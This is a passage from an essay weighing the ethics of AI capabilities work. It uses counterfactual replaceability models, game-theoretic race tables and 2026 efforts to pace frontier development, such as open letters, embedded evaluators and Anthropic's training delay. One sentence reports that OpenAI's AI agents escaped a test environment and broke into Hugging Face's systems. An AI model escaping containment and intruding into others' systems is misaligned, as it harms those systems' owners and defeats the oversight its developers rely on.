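People who work on capabilities often justify the work by its products and discoveries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he moved into AI in 2014 because he had become convinced it would be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

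The consistency objection applies to these benefits. If rivals would soon have found the engineer's savings, they would also have used them to look for cures. Because the same discovery leads to both the medicine and the danger, r_B should be close to r_C. Suppose B is 60, C is 100 and both discounts are 0.9. Her work is then worth 6 − 10 = −4, and no equal discount can make it positive. If she thinks B is larger than C, as many of her colleagues probably do, she can defend her work without the replaceability argument.

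She could reply that it matters that cures come sooner, because a few years can decide whether a patient lives. That is a good reason to value speed, but it supports her work only if her work changes the date, in which case it brings the danger forward too. This reply therefore contradicts her claim that AI would advance just as quickly without her.

That leaves her salary, her skills and her influence. Her salary counts in the same way as it did for MacAskill's Sophie. If the engineer gives away enough to do 5 units of good, and her replacement would have given nothing, the total rises from −4 to +1. Her skills count if she later uses them for safety work that few others would do. But somebody else would have learned similar skills in her place, so she has to use them better than that person would have.

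Influence is the hardest to judge. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspected that people overrate having someone who shares their values in a particular post, especially if AI systems will pursue their own goals no matter who switches them on. She would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try". Hinton left Google partly because, as he told Lazarus, anyone who works for an organisation inevitably self-censors to some extent.

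An engineer may also influence a company by turning down its job offer. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they rejected. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the engineer's choice of employer affects more than the supply of labour, and she should also consider what she could achieve by refusing the job and explaining why.

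### The version used by AI companies

Some AI companies make the same argument about themselves. They say that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful developers should be among those who build it. Hinton said that his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was quite concerned about AI but didn't think OpenAI would solve the problems by stopping its research.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Anthropic expected rapid progress to continue because developers were using far more computing power each year, and more computing power predictably produced more capable models. It also thought safety researchers needed the most advanced models, because the worst problems might arise only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods, such as debate, could only work on large models. The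 company accepted that safety-motivated research might accelerate dangerous technology, so it generally didn't publish its capabilities work. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but began releasing it only after the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

Amodei's theory was that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than "it would be if we didn’t exist". It would publish safety methods for other companies to adopt. Its good practices would also attract people its rivals also wanted to hire, so the rivals would copy those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

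This argument works only if the company's capabilities work is easy to replace and its safety influence is hard to replace. Suppose its capabilities work does 100 units of harm and its safety work does 30 units of good. If others would have supplied 20% of the good, the company reduces risk overall only if r_C is above 0.76. If they would have supplied 70%, r_C must be above 0.91.

Some evidence suggests that r_C is high. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical news post, reports Amodei's estimate that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The early history of Claude is better evidence. Other developers narrowed the gap within a year while Anthropic kept the model private, so they can hardly have done it by copying Claude.

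But Anthropic is itself part of this close race, and we can't observe how fast the other companies would go without it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The larger that lead was, the more Anthropic gave up by waiting, but also the longer the world would have gone without such a model if Anthropic hadn't built it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by a blogger who writes as Alberto, says two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Removing one of two leaders could slow progress much more than removing one of forty similar groups.

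As for the safety influence, OpenAI has clearly matched one of Anthropic's safety commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like that of employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said his company would do the same.

However, OpenAI had its own reasons. In July its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory had done enough on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for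 weeks. OpenAI might therefore have accepted outside inspectors a few months later without Anthropic's example, in which case r_B would be well above zero.

The recruiting story is weaker evidence because it comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, discussed it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He liked the mechanism but worried that candidates might praise a practice merely to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice mattered. Some critics had found the influence claim poorly supported from the start. In his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complained that the essay didn't discuss whether other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that its founders, funders and employees would face. Amodei's account of recruiting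 answers part of the first complaint but not the one about incentives, which became more pressing when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

The two requirements also conflict. Amodei says that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but it also does more to accelerate the field, so r_B and r_C fall together. Suppose Anthropic would have an r_B of 0.2 and an r_C of 0.7 in first place, and 0.5 and 0.9 in second. With the same benefit of 30 and harm of 100, Anthropic would be worth 24 − 30 = −6 in first place and 15 − 10 = +5 in second. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to try to lead, particularly since he thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low.

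A safety researcher might avoid the conflict by studying other companies' models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Embedded evaluators could make this easier, because an outsider with real access to a frontier model wouldn't need to help build one. But Mowshowitz wrote in December 2026 that the laboratories were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If that continues, it will strengthen Anthropic's argument that safety research needs a laboratory of its own.

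The value of such a laboratory also depends on how hard safety is. Anthropic described an optimistic case in which existing methods are nearly sufficient, a pessimistic one in which the problem is essentially unsolvable, and an intermediate one that takes a large research effort. In the optimistic case, rivals already have most of the methods they need, so much of the laboratory's benefit is replaceable, although its capabilities also do less harm. In the pessimistic case, its safety methods fail and it can help only by producing evidence that persuades others to stop. Its safety research is likely to make the most difference in the intermediate case, so anyone defending the laboratory has to estimate how likely that case is.

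Amodei says that if Anthropic concluded AI could not be built safely, it would stop. This is in tension with the argument for being at the frontier, since rivals would presumably carry on. He could still justify stopping if it persuaded some of them to stop too, or if he thinks a company should not build something catastrophic even when others will.

### Whether expecting a race creates one

A company that builds AI because its rivals will is also a rival whose plans the others consider. If they all reason this way, each may predict the others' actions correctly, and all may build a system that none would have built alone. One of Grace's models shows how the belief that rivals will build AI could be self-fulfilling, though she doesn't call it that.

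In the model, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. But if either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 10 units. Grace describes the results in words, and the table shows one player's expected payoff.

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
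|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player does better by copying the other. If they expect each other to hold back, both are content to do so, but if they expect a race, both build and lose 6 each. The risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent whether one player builds or both do, so all of it is replaceable if the other player builds and none of it is if they hold back. r_C is therefore either 1 or 0, depending on a choice that the other player is making for the same reasons.

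If q is the chance that the other player will build, building is worth −6q − (1 − q) and holding back is worth −10q, so building is better whenever q is above 0.2. Two companies that would both prefer to hold back will therefore race if each thinks the other is even 25 per cent likely to build, and afterwards each can say that the other would have built anyway.

With Grace's other numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both would still be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90 per cent, neither should build even if the other will. Grace says that she made the numbers up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times what the research costs, which would make holding back more attractive. Her point was that people assume they are in an arms race without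 checking.

Google's handling of chatbots may be a real example. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had kept chatbots for quite a long time and behaved responsibly by not releasing them, but that it had "no choice" after OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft. If he is right, OpenAI could not have defended the release by saying that Google was about to do the same. Google had the capability, so the research was replaceable, but it released its own chatbot because a rival had gone first. Hinton's account may be generous, since he had worked at Google for a decade and wanted to say good things about it.

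Grace also disputes that valuable technologies are inevitable. Scientists have barely attempted human cloning, even though it might make a country more competitive and governments never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Researchers who were worried about early genetic engineering organised a moratorium on their own work. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. People can also be slow to develop a technology when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

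These examples show that a strong incentive doesn't guarantee someone will act on it. They are less reassuring about AI today, because Grace chose cases of restraint, and few of them involved companies that had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The delay over penicillin came before anyone had shown that the drug worked. Once a company has demonstrated an AI capability, rivals usually copy it within months.

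Even when the other side is certain to race, joining in may be a mistake. In another of Grace's models, a developer divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of its safety work also makes its rival's system safer. The model assumes that badly aligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and would use its power somewhat worse than the developer would. The developer still does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because a half-safe system built by the rival is better than an unsafe one built by the developer.

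That conclusion depends on the rival using the developer's safety work. Amodei assumes the same when he expects other companies to adopt Anthropic's published methods. But if they do, a company could help by publishing methods without competing at the frontier. Anthropic's best answer is that it needs frontier models to develop the methods, and that rivals pay more attention to a competitor.

### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

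In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies tried to change what "someone else" would do. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. Mowshowitz, who quotes the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that it asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

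The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The engineer's defence rests on the same premise, but the signatories used it to argue for acting together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is correct, companies need enforceable limits, because each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down. If the danger is great enough that each would rather hold back when the others do, as in the table, they mainly need a way to check that the others are holding back.

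Anthropic pledged in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do. But if each company prefers to slow down when the others do, a conditional pledge can help start a slowdown, provided that outsiders can verify who is keeping it.

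Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators partly for this purpose. His other steps were government-supported coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to slow down without halting training, provided China didn't overtake the United States and its allies.

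Grace guessed in 2022, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown. The response to Amodei's proposal partly tested that guess. Alberto lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might only withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

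In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had then, on its own, postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work and that more than a hundred others were following, although smaller experiments continued. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable successors. Amodei asked Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

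If capabilities are as replaceable as the laboratory version of the defence requires, a delay by one company hardly slows AI. The delay can still be worthwhile, since rivals can't secure Anthropic's model on its behalf, and the engineers who changed teams may do safety work that nobody else would have done. The delay could also provide evidence on r_C, if outsiders could see whether rivals filled the gap or slowed down too. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, before the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can verify the new one. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

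An engineer who signed the July letter can keep her job without contradicting herself, since she can believe both that quitting on her own would change little and that everyone should slow down together. But she can't treat what others will do as fixed if she has any chance of changing it. And if the companies did agree to a limit and hers secretly broke it, the others would no longer be doing the same work, so most of the harm from the extra capability would not have happened without the breach.
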